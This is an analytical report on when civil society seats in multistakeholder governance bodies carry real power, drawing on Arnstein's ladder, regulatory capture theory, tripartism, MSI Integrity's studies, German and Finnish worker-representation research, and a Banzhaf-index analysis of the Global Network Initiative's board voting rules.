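# When civil society seats in technology governance bodies carry real power

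## What is a civil society seat, and when does it carry power?

A multistakeholder initiative is a body in which companies, civil society and sometimes governments jointly set or oversee standards of conduct. Civil society means organised groups outside business and government, including human rights organisations, consumer associations, trade unions, academics, and the communities that an industry affects. Such initiatives certify coffee and palm oil, inspect garment factories, and check how internet companies respond when governments demand their users' data.

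Most of them date from the 1990s and 2000s. Campaigners and journalists had exposed sweatshops, deforestation on indigenous peoples' land and internet companies that handed over private data to repressive governments. The states concerned could not or would not regulate multinational firms, so campaigners and companies wrote rules together. MSI Integrity, a human rights organisation that began in 2010 as a project at Harvard Law School, keeps a database of forty initiatives that set standards across borders, including Fairtrade International, the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil and the Fair Labor Association.

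Civil society has seats in nearly all such bodies, but the value of those seats is disputed. Supporters hold that campaigners who take part get stricter rules than companies would write alone. Critics hold that companies benefit from the reputations of the groups beside them and give up little in return; MSI Integrity titled its report on the forty initiatives *Not Fit-for-Purpose*. The dispute has since extended to AI. Van Geuns (2025), in *Beyond the Façade*, dismissed AI ethics boards and stakeholder roundtables as "participation-washing", in which companies and governments fund advisory councils but remain free to ignore them.

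### Constituencies and kinds of seat

Many initiatives sort their members into constituencies, which are groups of one kind of member (companies, NGOs, investors, academics) that choose their own representatives. A representative elected by other NGOs has to answer to them, but one picked by the companies has no such electorate and may owe the seat to the people they negotiate with.

Seats also differ in what the holder can do. Someone with a voting seat votes in the body that makes the decision. Someone with an advisory seat sits on a body whose opinions the decision-maker may lawfully disregard. A consultative role is weaker still, because the group has no permanent seat and the decision-maker chooses when to ask for its views and on what question.

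Organisations often use one word, "engagement", for all of these. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, criticises policy frameworks for failing to distinguish gathering opinions from sharing binding authority. It cites a review of 80 self-described participatory AI projects, the vast majority of which consulted particular communities on narrow implementation details.

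### Arnstein's ladder

The usual vocabulary for these differences comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) drew on federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, especially Model Cities, on which Arnstein had advised the government. Officials in these programmes had put residents on many boards and committees. Arnstein thought most of this changed nothing, and that participation without a shift of power was "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

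Arnstein arranged participation on a ladder of eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation, in which officials put residents on rubber-stamp committees to engineer support, and therapy, in which they treat residents' powerlessness as an illness to cure. She did not count either as participation. She called the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because people can hear and speak but have no means of making their views count. On the sixth rung, partnership, residents negotiate with officials and share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone. The seventh, delegated power, gives residents the dominant say over a plan, and the eighth, citizen control, puts them in charge of the whole programme.

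Placation can include a vote. Arnstein's example is a school board or police commission with a few hand-picked poor members, who answer to no organised community and whom the established members easily outvote, so their voting seats are token ones. A minority of seats can still carry a good deal of power if other rights come with it. In Philadelphia, the residents' organisation held five of the eleven seats on the Model Cities policy committee. It could also draw up its own plans, and the city's agency could not submit a plan to the city council until it had settled its differences with the residents. That gave the residents blocking power, the ability to stop a decision. They had less initiating power, the ability to get a decision taken, because federal law left the final vote with the elected council. The same limit applied in New Haven, Connecticut, even though one neighbourhood's corporation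 held a majority, with eleven of twenty-one seats.

Officials seldom offered such terms unprompted. Of the first seventy-five Model Cities, Arnstein counted about fifteen that shared power to any significant degree, and all but one of those did so after residents made angry demands. The Philadelphia group got its terms after a spokesman threatened to mobilise the neighbourhood against the city's grant application.

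Arnstein herself pointed out several of the ladder's limits, including that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. One of her own examples shows another limit. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers were overcharging them. Residents replied that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead of classes. This was consultation, which the ladder ranks as tokenism, yet it changed the plan. The rungs rank people's formal control over a decision, which is a good guide to how secure their influence is but a less certain guide to whether they had any in a particular case.

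### Capture, compromise and agreement

Capture occurs when a rule-making or oversight body is steered towards the interests of the firms it oversees. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the columnist Gerald O'Driscoll accused the American offshore drilling regulator of acting as a rubber stamp for BP. The Tobin Project, a research organisation, quotes his description of the general pattern, in which agencies "come to identify with the regulated industry and protect its interests".

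Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, put this in a simple formula in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Let V_a be what a decision is worth to the public interest that the overseer should serve, and V_f what it is worth to the firm. A captured overseer acts as if its payoff were

αV_f + (1 − α)V_a

where α runs from 0 (no capture) to 1 (the overseer wants exactly what the firm wants). Suppose a strict rule brings the public 10 and costs companies 6, while a weak rule brings the public 4 and costs companies 1. An overseer with α at 0 prefers the strict rule. So does one with α at 0.5, who weighs both sides equally. Once α passes about 0.55 the overseer prefers the weak rule, although the public and the companies taken together do better under the strict one. Some regard for a company's costs is thus harmless, and Ayres and Braithwaite argue that it can even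 help, since it stops regulators from punishing firms that are already cooperating.

Compromise does not change α. A campaign group that wants the strict rule may accept something in between because the alternative is no rule, but it still wants the strict one. In an honest agreement, the group and the companies favoured the same rule before they met, so nobody gave anything up. Compromise, honest agreement and capture can all end in the same signed document, which makes them hard for an outsider to tell apart. Capture can also happen without a bribe or lobbying campaign. Ayres and Braithwaite mention regulators who avoid confrontation because fighting is unpleasant, and an NGO delegate who meets the same company delegates every quarter for years must face the same temptation.

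### Three forms of power

Power is most visible when parties want different things and one of them prevails. In a 1961 study of New Haven, the political scientist Robert Dahl looked at who got their way on key issues. He concluded that no single elite ran the city, because different groups won on different questions.

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that studying decisions misses the issues that never come up for decision. By "nondecision-making" they meant the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues, through a community's prevailing values or through its institutions and procedures. Arnstein gave an example from the same city a few years later. Officials called about 300 residents to a meeting about a Model Cities grant that the officials had already drafted. Faced with a hostile audience, they asked for a show of hands for and against each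 component, such as a health clinic. The residents formally decided every item, but only from a list the officials had chosen.

The third form of power, which the political theorist Steven Lukes added to the other two, is shaping what people want. There may be no open or hidden conflict, because the weaker party has come to see the existing arrangement as natural or has never learned of an alternative. Arnstein described surveys in which poor mothers put small playgrounds at the top of their wish lists, and she suspected they would have ranked them lower had they known that a free health insurance plan was possible. This form is the hardest to establish, because an observer must claim to know that people would want something else under better conditions. A civil society delegate may learn from serving on a body which demands count as "realistic", and stop making the others.

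### The empty-seat test

In the rest of this report, a seat carries power if the outcome would have been different had it been empty. Bachrach and Baratz reasoned in a similar way about a sentry who levels his gun and orders a stranger to halt. If the stranger stops because he fears the gun, the sentry has exercised power. If he stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, he would have stopped for an unarmed one too. Their definition of power requires a conflict of interests and a threat that the other side believes. The empty-seat test is somewhat wider, because it also counts influence by argument or information, as in Denver. But where interests conflict, a group with no sanction can rely only on the companies' goodwill.

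The test is hard to apply. Suppose a body with six company seats and three NGO seats writes rules for telephone companies. It votes nine to nothing to make each company publish, every year, the number of government requests for customer data it has received, and the minutes record no argument.

Perhaps the companies had wanted to publish every third year but wrote "every year" into the first draft because they expected the NGOs to denounce the longer interval in public. In that case, the seats made a large difference but left no evidence of it. Bachrach and Baratz discuss the same problem as the "rule of anticipated reactions", a term from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. A president who sends Congress only the bills it will like may see all of them pass, but that alone does not mean the president has power over Congress.

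Or perhaps the companies had always meant to publish every year and invited only NGOs that were content with that, leaving out any group that wanted them to refuse unlawful requests as well as count them. In that case the seats made no difference, though the minutes would be the same as if they had. Even a fierce debate would not settle whether the seats mattered, since the NGOs might have won a five-to-four vote on the publication date while nobody ever proposed refusing unlawful requests.

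A voting record is therefore weak evidence by itself. Better evidence includes changes to early drafts, comparisons with similar bodies that lack the seats, what happened after a group walked out, and who chose the members. Van Geuns makes a related complaint about AI governance, where organisations count the stakeholders they consult but do not ask whether the input had any effect.

### Tripartism

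The best-known proposal for a seat that would pass the test comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991), which they expanded in *Responsive Regulation* a year later. They began with a dilemma about regulators. A study of ninety-six Australian agencies had found that agencies prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies or a single industry, when the same inspectors kept returning to the same firms, and when many inspectors came from the industry. This pattern could equally reflect capture or healthy cooperation, which grows when people expect to deal with each other again. The standard protections against capture, such as rotating inspectors and narrowing their discretion, also weaken cooperation.

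Their answer was to add a third player, a public interest group, with three rights:

- access for the group and all its members to all the information the regulator has;
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate;
- the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the law.

Ayres and Braithwaite's clearest example is workplace safety. An elected union representative would accompany the inspector, question managers at the closing meeting and receive the report. If the inspector wrongly declined to shut down a dangerous machine, the representative could take the case forward. Most Australian states had recently passed similar reforms. Ayres and Braithwaite think the right to sue gives the seat its power, because a firm and a regulator have little reason to heed someone who can do nothing once the meeting ends. They expected groups to sue rarely.

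The arrangement also makes capture more expensive. If the regulator and each of N groups can enforce the law separately, a firm gains nothing by winning over the regulator alone, because any of the groups can still take it to court. If each costs the same amount L to capture, the firm must spend (N + 1)L instead of L for the same benefit, which is five times as much when there are four groups.

The group itself needs oversight, but any further overseer would need an overseer too. Ayres and Braithwaite based their solution on the economics of contestable markets, in which a firm with few competitors still keeps its prices down if a newcomer could easily enter and take its customers. A public interest group should likewise keep its seat only as long as no rival can show that it would do the job better. Its officers should face challengers at elections, and members who suspect a sell-out should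 be able to leave and found a new group with a claim to the seat. For that they need to know what their representative agreed to, which is why the right to information belongs to all the members. A group with a permanent seat and no rival is easier to capture, because the firm has to win it over only once.

The possibility that a group will take its seat can matter even while the seat is empty. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations could staff only about fifty committees of the national standards association at any time. For others it declined a place "for the time being" and asked for the drafts and minutes. The association warned it about important standards anyway, because the Federation would probably have found out later and caused political trouble. The Federation had an outside option, something it could do without the body's cooperation. The empty-seat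 test should therefore use as its comparison a body where the group has no place and no way to claim one, not just a meeting the group missed.

Businesses fear that under tripartism, zealots would sue firms that were cooperating in good faith. A study of thirty-four American states gave this some support, associating greater labour involvement with less effective safety enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite replied that the study measured involvement by complaints, which poor enforcement may itself provoke. They added that groups shut out of negotiations have every reason to take what they can in court, because they will have no part in the next deal. Other critics worry that the third player will be too weak. A 1993 reply, *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, argued that the scheme underrates the subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and would probably not make regulation serve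 the general welfare any better. Ayres and Braithwaite had already conceded that their case was "purely theoretical", and that tripartism fails where the weaker party has no power base and no information of its own.

They also designed it for enforcing laws that a legislature had already passed, and considered a single group too narrow a base for writing new ones. Most multistakeholder initiatives write their own rules and have no statute under which an NGO could sue. A civil society member there must instead rely on its vote or on the damage it could do by leaving.

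## Do civil society seats change what companies do?

Researchers have counted the seats in most initiatives that set standards across borders. *The New Regulators?* (2017), from MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, catalogues 45 voluntary initiatives that set rules for companies or governments in more than one country. Two people read each initiative's website separately, and a third reconciled their notes. The team then asked the initiatives to check their entries, and ten replied with corrections or clarifications.

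| Feature | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| Companies and civil society both sit on the main decision-making body | 43 of 44 |
| Governments sit on it | 19 of 44 |
| Affected people sit on it | 6 of 44 |
| Civil society is the largest group | 18 of 43 |
| Companies are the largest group | 16 of 43 |
| Companies and civil society have equal numbers | 7 of 43 |
| One group outnumbers every other by at least two to one | 17 of 43 |
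| The initiative can sanction members | 35 of 45 |
| Outsiders can complain about a member | 18 of 45 |

The totals vary because one initiative disclosed nothing about who sat on its main body, and another did not say how many seats each group held.

Civil society had a place in 98% of initiatives and was the largest group slightly more often than companies were. The people the standards are meant to protect, such as factory workers, small farmers and villagers near mines, had a place in only 14%. The Fair Labor Association's mission is to protect workers' rights, yet workers had no direct part in its decisions.

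In 40% of initiatives, one group had at least twice as many seats as any other, and companies dominated the most lopsided boards. At the ICTI Care Process (a toy industry scheme), the Program for the Endorsement of Forest Certification and the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, companies had at least four times as many representatives as any other group. Unlike the Forest Stewardship Council, none of the three had a voting rule to correct for this.

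Even a majority achieves little if the body cannot enforce its decisions. Ten of the 45 initiatives had no power to suspend, expel or otherwise sanction members that broke the rules. Another 22 had that power but did not publish the evaluations outsiders would need to judge whether they used it properly. Only the remaining 13 had the power and published evaluations. The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, which cover how oil and mining companies use security forces, could sanction members but relied entirely on members' own voluntary reports.

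### MSI Integrity's verdict

Three years later, MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reached a harsher judgement after examining forty initiatives. Over a decade, its staff had interviewed hundreds of people, read more than 1,500 pages of procedures and policies, and watched some initiatives at work. They used a checklist of design features that MSI Integrity considered necessary but not sufficient for a human rights body to succeed. They acknowledged that they lacked the capacity to document what the forty initiatives had achieved on the ground.

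They concluded that the initiatives do not effectively hold companies to account, protect people from abuse or give victims redress. The initiatives could still help companies and campaigners learn from each other and build trust. This sometimes led to better conduct where companies sincerely wanted to change, but the initiatives could do little when that goodwill ran out.

Much of the evidence concerns what the rules leave out. Of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives, only one required that workers receive a living wage by a fixed date. MSI Integrity also found that none of the ten oldest and ten newest initiatives had monitoring procedures that dealt with the full range of risks people face when they report abuse, such as reprisals or the lack of an independent interpreter. Twenty-seven of the forty initiatives had some way for people to bring complaints, but only seven of those disclosed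 the outcomes and only three required the harmed person's input on the remedy. Civil society members with real influence would presumably have insisted on stronger rules.

MSI Integrity offered several reasons why civil society members had not won major reforms. They generally need company votes to pass one, because decisions require a majority or a consensus. The work is technical and takes a lot of time, and NGOs, especially those from poorer countries, have much less money and staff for it than companies do. A company that dislikes a proposal can ask for further study or another round of drafting, and each delay uses up more of the NGOs' budget. NGOs also differ among themselves, so they have to spend effort agreeing on a position before negotiating with others.

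### Why the largest group can still lose

These two sets of findings are hard to fully reconcile. If civil society is the largest group on 18 of 43 boards, companies cannot be winning simply by outnumbering it.

Part of the answer is that the largest group may not have a majority. On a board with five NGO members, four company members and three from governments or investment firms, a reform that requires two-thirds of the votes needs eight. The NGOs must win over all three of the others or some of the company members. The companies can block the reform with one ally, or with none if the board works by consensus. The same number of seats therefore gives companies that are content with the current standard more of what they want, because they only have to stop changes, while the NGOs have to get them passed.

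The label "civil society" also covers many kinds of people. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center warned that initiatives may count anyone who works for an NGO or a university, even someone without relevant expertise or any connection to the communities concerned. In the interview *Rethinking MSIs*, MSI Integrity added that most NGOs in these bodies are large international groups or have their offices in capital cities, and that few see it as their job to represent affected communities. Companies may also influence who gets the seats. At Bonsucro, which certifies sugar cane, an industry-dominated members' council could veto the choice of board members.

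Membership is voluntary, so companies can also leave. MSI Integrity reported that in the worst cases members withdrew because they did not want to remedy an abuse. NGOs with enough votes to punish or expel a company therefore risk losing their influence over it if they use those votes, and an initiative that loses its large companies has little left to govern.

Another possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that companies have less reason to fight over seats on a body that cannot punish them, so civil society may hold the most seats on the bodies with the least power. The 2017 study reported board composition and sanctioning powers separately, so its published percentages do not show whether the two are related.

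Some critics think the problem goes back to how companies and campaigners set these bodies up. *Be Wary of the Fox(es)*, by Rebecca Tweedie, a former intern at MSI Integrity, and Tyler Giannini, its co-founder, compares the companies to a fox that guards the chicken coop and also designs and builds it. Tweedie and Giannini argue that campaigners invited the companies behind human rights scandals to help create the institutions that would oversee them, and that the companies used their position to push for weaker standards and then avoided complying even with those. In their account, capture happens gradually and through legitimate procedures, much as elected leaders can dismantle a democracy without a coup.

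That would explain why a board with many NGO members produces weak rules without any obvious abuse of process. But Tweedie and Giannini also find it suspicious that industry's power can "seem reasonable", which makes their claim hard to disprove, since a compromise or an honest agreement would seem reasonable too.

### A founder's reply

MSI Integrity and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic jointly published the commentaries, which include Bennett Freeman's reply, "Time to Bury MSIs?—Not so Fast". Freeman based his defence on four initiatives he had helped create or run. He led the process that produced the Voluntary Principles, co-founded the Global Network Initiative (in which internet companies and NGOs agree how to respond to government censorship and surveillance), and sat on the early boards of the Fair Labor Association and the Extractive Industries Transparency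 Initiative (which has companies and governments disclose oil, gas and mining payments).

His main objection was that MSI Integrity had judged the initiatives against a goal their founders never had. The founders wanted to supplement governments, not replace them, and saw the early rules as a baseline that laws would later reinforce. He also argued that the seats have practical effects, because companies in these initiatives must show representatives of the other constituencies, including human rights NGOs, how they have carried out their commitments.

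Freeman acknowledged that the Fair Labor Association had no trade unions on its board, that the Voluntary Principles lacked external transparency, and that some governments harassed activists who took part in the extractive industries initiative. He also conceded that it is hard to show that any of the four initiatives had a direct positive impact, partly because violations that companies avoided are hard to count. His encouraging examples included a May 2020 statement by the Global Network Initiative against network shutdowns and a joint statement on police brutality by company and NGO members of the Voluntary Principles. These public statements are not evidence that any company changed how it operates.

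His point about ambition is fair to the founders, but it does not answer the criticism. MSI Integrity found that more than three-quarters of the initiatives used words like "sustainable", "fair" or "responsible" in their names or missions, and that at least 16 of 23 national action plans on business and human rights referred to such initiatives. Consumers and officials may therefore be relying on the initiatives for protection that the founders never promised. Freeman and MSI Integrity agree that governments should regulate as well. They disagree about how much the initiatives add in the meantime, an empirical question that neither side's evidence can settle.

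### What the evidence leaves out

MSI Integrity's studies drew heavily on what the initiatives publish about themselves. An initiative may have a complaints procedure that no one uses, or apply private pressure that it doesn't report on its website. The counts also depend on how researchers read the documents. MSI Integrity found in 2017 that 18 of 45 initiatives let outsiders complain about members, and in 2020 it counted 27 of 40 with a grievance mechanism. Some initiatives may have added one between the two counts, or the researchers may have applied different criteria.

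A more serious gap is that neither study has a comparison group. MSI Integrity documented continuing abuses, so the initiatives did not end abuse, but it might have been worse without them. Only five of the twenty oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on affected people in the previous five years. This is a good reason to distrust their claims of success, since a body that assures the public that its members behave well ought to have evidence, but it is a weaker reason to conclude that the initiatives had no effect.

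Researchers have done more comparisons in farming and forestry than in other sectors, because labels let them compare certified producers with uncertified ones. MSI Integrity reviewed this work and found the results mixed and inconclusive. In other sectors, a growing body of research has cast doubt on whether voluntary standards and audits improve working conditions.

Clearer results from certification would still be weak evidence about the effect of seats. Even if certified forests lost fewer trees than similar uncertified ones, the cause might be the auditors, the higher price for certified timber or the wording of the standard, and a company association with no NGO members could supply all three. Comparing rival labels would be more informative, since some give NGOs many more seats than others do, but the labels also differ in their rules and in the kinds of producer they attract. The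 ideal comparison would be between organisations that differ only in whether an outside group has seats, and that did not choose whether to grant them.

### Worker seats on German boards

German company law produced almost exactly this situation, and *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) uses it to estimate what workers gain from seats on company boards.

German stock corporations have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints, pays and dismisses the executives and often has to approve large investments. From 1952, stock corporations had to give one-third of their supervisory seats to representatives elected by the workforce. A last-minute political compromise in 1994 abolished this requirement for small corporations, such as those with 200 employees, if they were founded on or after 10 August of that year. Older ones had to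 keep their worker representatives permanently.

Jäger and colleagues compared corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. Their main sample for wages had 229 corporations. As a further check, they used limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, to remove differences due only to a company's age. They found no sign that owners had rushed or delayed incorporation to get the rules they preferred. The comparison is close to the empty-seat test, with the law deciding which seats stayed empty.

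Worker directors made no detectable difference to wages. Their estimated effect on a firm's pay premium, the amount it pays above what its workers' characteristics would predict, ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%. None of the estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the simplest comparison ruled out an effect above 4%. Workers in firms with worker directors also did not get a larger share when their firm did well. In corporations without worker directors, 10% more output per worker (measured as value added) went with a pay premium about 0.7% higher, and the relationship was nearly the same in corporations that had them.

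The seats may still have changed other things. In the main estimates, corporations with worker directors had over 50% more buildings, machinery and other fixed assets per worker, although the margins of error were wide. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted in 1979 that owners would invest less once workers had a say, because workers could claim part of the returns. The seats had no detectable effect on profits. Any influence the worker directors had apparently did not come at the owners' expense.

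Jäger and colleagues suggested three reasons for the lack of an effect on wages. Owners always keep the majority of seats, so worker directors may have real influence only on questions that matter little to owners, and wages are unlikely to be one of them. The supervisory board also does not set wages directly, and worker directors have a legal duty to the corporation, which may bring them closer to the owners' point of view. The researchers also checked whether sector-wide union agreements had left the boards with nothing to decide, but the effect was just as small in industries where fewer firms followed such agreements.

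Older evidence hints that the number of seats matters. A 1951 German law gave workers half the board seats in large coal, iron and steel companies. A 1981 study by Jan Svejnar, cited by Jäger and colleagues, compared these industries with others and associated the change with wages about 6% higher. Svejnar had only industry averages, and the industries may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the 1994 comparison. It is consistent with the idea that workers with half the seats can win changes that workers with a third cannot.

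### Advisory seats in Finland

*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) studies seats with even less formal authority, created by a Finnish law that from 1991 gave workers a right to representation in firms with at least 150 employees. Workers and managers could negotiate the form of representation. If they could not agree, workers were entitled to 20% of the seats on a board or management group, and the firm chose which one. Even then, the worker representatives had no say in wages, strikes or the appointment of managers.

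In practice, only 50% to 60% of the firms set up any representation, and only about a quarter of those followed the statutory model. Many of the others created advisory councils or put workers on boards without equal voting rights. In a 2020 survey answered by 111 worker representatives, fewer than 20% thought they could affect wages, and fewer than 5% thought they could affect strategic decisions such as outsourcing. One representative said in an interview that "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided". Only 20% of those surveyed responded, but their answers are consistent with what the law provided.

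Harju and colleagues compared firms above and below the 150-employee line, before and after the law took effect. Output per worker rose by about 7% more in the firms covered by the law. The rate at which workers lost their jobs and became unemployed or left the workforce fell by about 2 percentage points, or 14%. Pay rose by about 1.6%, a marginally significant increase, and the researchers could rule out a rise above 3.6%. Workers were no less likely to move to another employer and took no fewer sick days, though there were some signs that they were more satisfied with their jobs. The journal version, *Voice at Work* (2025), still reports the productivity gain and places the drop in involuntary job losses in the context of a recession.

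An advisory body, which counts as tokenism on Arnstein's ladder, therefore seems to have changed something that mattered to workers. Harju and colleagues think it worked by helping managers and workers share information. A manager who can explain to worker representatives that orders have collapsed may find it easier to agree with them on a response other than redundancies, and representatives can tell managers things they would not otherwise hear. Avoiding layoffs was among the goals that representatives named most often. The gains came in areas where better information could help both sides, while pay, where one side's gain is more directly the other's loss, hardly changed.

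### From worker directors to NGO delegates

Other research has reached similar conclusions. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022), a review of the evidence, compared countries before and after they introduced worker representation between the 1960s and the 2010s, and found no effect on the wider economy or on the quality of industrial relations. It argues that this is partly because the laws give workers little authority, and partly because countries that pass them already have a good deal of informal consultation. *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, concluded that worker directors are usually in the minority and do not substantially shift high-level decisions, though they may learn things on the board that are useful in wage bargaining elsewhere.

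These findings apply to multistakeholder initiatives only with some caution, because a German worker director has a stronger position than an NGO delegate in several respects. The workforce elects the director, the law guarantees the seat, and the company cannot withdraw. The director sits on the company's own board with the same rights as the shareholders' representatives, while the NGO delegate sits on an outside body that may see only what the company chooses to report. If one-third of the seats did not raise wages even with these advantages, a minority of NGO seats in a voluntary body is unlikely to impose large costs on companies by voting alone.

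In other respects the NGO is better placed than workers on a German supervisory board. Its delegate need not owe the company a duty or depend on it for a salary, and can campaign against it in public. The initiative also writes the rules on the subject the NGO cares about, whereas a supervisory board does not set wages. German workers already had unions to bargain for them, so a board seat could add less for them than it might for a group with no other way to influence the company.

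One result in the German study suggests that such other routes can instead make a seat more valuable. Jäger and colleagues split their sample by how common works councils were in each industry. A works council is an elected workplace body, separate from the supervisory board, with a legal right to take part in decisions on matters such as working hours and staffing. Where works councils were common, worker directors were associated with average wages about 10% to 12% higher, though the estimates were imprecise and the gain in the pay premium was only 3% to 4%. Where works councils were rare, there was no gain. Many worker directors also sit on the works council, so an executive who ignores them in the boardroom may have to deal with them again over a reorganisation.

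## Which voting rules give a minority of seats leverage?

German owners could outvote worker directors because they kept a majority of the board seats. Many multistakeholder initiatives avoid this by requiring more than a simple majority, such as two-thirds of the votes or support within each constituency. Some of these rules may let a group with three of thirteen seats block a proposal that the other ten support. Identifying this leverage requires counting the possible votes, not just the seats.

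### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power by how often that member's vote would change the outcome. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in 1965 to criticise county boards that gave some members more votes than others.

To calculate each member's share of voting power, one lists every combination of yes and no votes in which the motion passes. A member has a "swing" in each combination where the motion would fail without their yes vote. Their share is their number of swings divided by the total for all members.

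Suppose three shareholders hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. Any two of them can pass it. When exactly two vote in favor, both votes are essential, but when all three do, no single vote is. This gives six cases in which a shareholder's vote is essential, two for each shareholder, so the one with 2% of the votes has a third of the power. If the motion needed 52 votes, that shareholder would have no power, because the motion would pass only if the other two agreed, and their votes would be enough.

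### The Global Network Initiative's board

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which works on censorship and surveillance, has a voting rule complicated enough that a minority's leverage is worth calculating. Under its *Governance Charter*, last revised in April 2024, a full board has six company directors, three NGO directors, two academics, one investor and an independent chair who can vote. Each constituency chooses its own directors.

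The board tries to reach consensus. If it fails, major decisions need a super-majority, which the charter defines as two-thirds of the full board and at least 50% of each constituency. This is a form of double majority, a rule that requires both a set share of all votes and a set share within each constituency. Two-thirds of thirteen is 8.67, so a motion needs nine votes. These must include at least three companies, two NGOs, one academic and the investor. Several groups can therefore block a major decision:

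- any two NGO directors, because the third is only a third of the constituency;
- both academics together;
- the investor alone;
- any four company directors, because the other two are only a third of theirs;
- any five directors of any kind, because only eight votes remain.

Thirteen directors can vote yes or no in 8,192 (2^13) combinations. One can count the combinations that pass by starting with the number of companies in favour. The investor must always vote yes, and enough of the three NGO directors, the two academics and the chair must agree to bring the total to nine and meet each constituency's minimum.

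| Companies voting yes | Ways to choose them | Ways the other six directors can complete a passing vote | Passing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| 4 | 15 | 18 | 270 |
| 5 | 6 | 24 | 144 |
| 6 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | | | 578 |

Only 578 combinations of votes, or 7%, pass. Under a simple majority of seven out of thirteen, exactly half would. The two-thirds threshold of nine votes accounts for most of the difference, leaving 1,093 combinations. The constituency requirement rules out 515 of those.

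The threshold alone would make decisions harder but leave every director with equal power. The constituency requirement is what redistributes it.

| Constituency | Seats | Share of power, 7 of 13 | Share of power, super-majority | Swings per director, super-majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 46% | 35% | 210 |
| NGOs | 3 | 23% | 28% | 334 |
| Academics | 2 | 15% | 15% | 276 |
| Investor | 1 | 8% | 16% | 578 |
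| Chair | 1 | 8% | 5% | 190 |

The NGOs' share rises by about five percentage points and the companies' falls by eleven. The investor gains most, because no motion can pass without that one vote. The rule favours small constituencies in general, so its value to human rights groups depends partly on whether the investor and the academics tend to side with them.

### Blocking and initiating power at GNI

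These percentages compare the directors with one another, but every director has fewer swings under the super-majority rule than under a simple majority. Each director has 924 swings under a simple majority, while an NGO director has 334 under the super-majority rule, so the NGOs have a larger share of a much smaller total.

Moving from a simple majority to the charter's rule gives an NGO director more blocking power but less initiating power. Blocking power can be measured as the share of passing vote combinations that a director could defeat by switching from yes to no. For an NGO director, it rises from 23% to 58%. Initiating power is the share of failing combinations that the director could make pass by switching from no to yes, and it falls from 23% to 4%. The company directors also gain blocking power, from 23% to 36%, and their initiating power drops to 3%.

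This arrangement serves the NGOs better if they want to preserve existing rules than if they want stricter ones. Two of them can stop the board from weakening GNI's principles, making company assessments less demanding, or exempting a company from the charter, but they can do little to get a stricter rule passed. They also have little power to get decisions against companies passed, because the charter requires a super-majority to determine whether a member complies, to place a company on "special review" for failing to meet its obligations, and to expel a member. At least three company directors must therefore agree before the board can find any company non-compliant. If seven votes were enough, the seven directors who do not represent companies could do so by themselves.

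Conflict-of-interest rules do not remove this obstacle. If the company under review has a director on the board, that director may have to step aside, but an alternate from another company can vote instead. If nobody fills the place, half of the five remaining company directors still rounds up to three. The charter's glossary defines compliance as a determination by "independent members of the Board" but does not explain who these are. If the phrase excludes company directors, they would have no vote on the compliance finding, but the board would still need three of them to impose a special review or expel the company.

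The rule for routine decisions, such as the budget, the admission of members, and the approval of the outside assessors who evaluate companies, is also ambiguous. These decisions need a simple majority, defined as "50 percent plus one of the full Board". Half of the thirteen seats plus one is seven and a half, which could mean seven votes, the usual majority, or eight, the next whole number. If the threshold is seven, the seven non-company directors can pass a budget without any company votes. If it is eight, the six companies can block any routine decision by voting together, and the share of possible vote combinations that pass drops from 50% to 29%.

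Vacancies can also change how many directors it takes to block a decision. The Global Network Initiative's *Board of Directors* page lists directors from Meta, Google, Nokia, Orange and Microsoft, which suggests that the sixth company seat is open. The charter divides an open seat's vote equally among the constituency's other directors, so each of the five would have 1.2 votes. Three of them could then block a major decision, because the other two would have only 2.4 of the companies' six votes. When all six seats are filled, blocking a major decision takes four directors.

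Board size matters for the same reason. The Global Network Initiative's *Board of Directors (2017 – 2020)* lists ten company directors, five from civil society, and at least two each from the academics and investors. *GNI welcomes Board of Directors 2024-2027!* (2024) announced a smaller board. Companies still have twice as many seats as NGOs. With two investors, each would have been half the constituency, so a 50% rule would not have let either block a decision alone.

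GNI publishes only summaries of its board meetings, and these omit confidential discussions and do not attribute views to anyone. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its super-majority rule has ever changed a decision.

### What the index ignores

The calculation treats all 8,192 combinations as equally likely, as if each director tossed a coin, but real directors have allies. If each GNI constituency always voted as a bloc, any of the four could stop a major decision and the chair's vote would never matter. Each constituency would then have a quarter of the power, however many seats it held. This is the best defence of the Global Network Initiative's *Who We Are*, which describes the constituencies as having "equal voice". But some groups find it easier to stay united than others. A company may hesitate to find another company non-compliant because it expects a similar review of its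 own conduct, while NGOs from different countries may disagree about which abuses matter most.

The index also does not measure financial dependence. It counts a director whose organisation needs money from a company the same as one whose organisation does not, and GNI gets part of its funding from its member companies. The index does not measure persuasion either, which may matter more than votes on a board that usually works by consensus.

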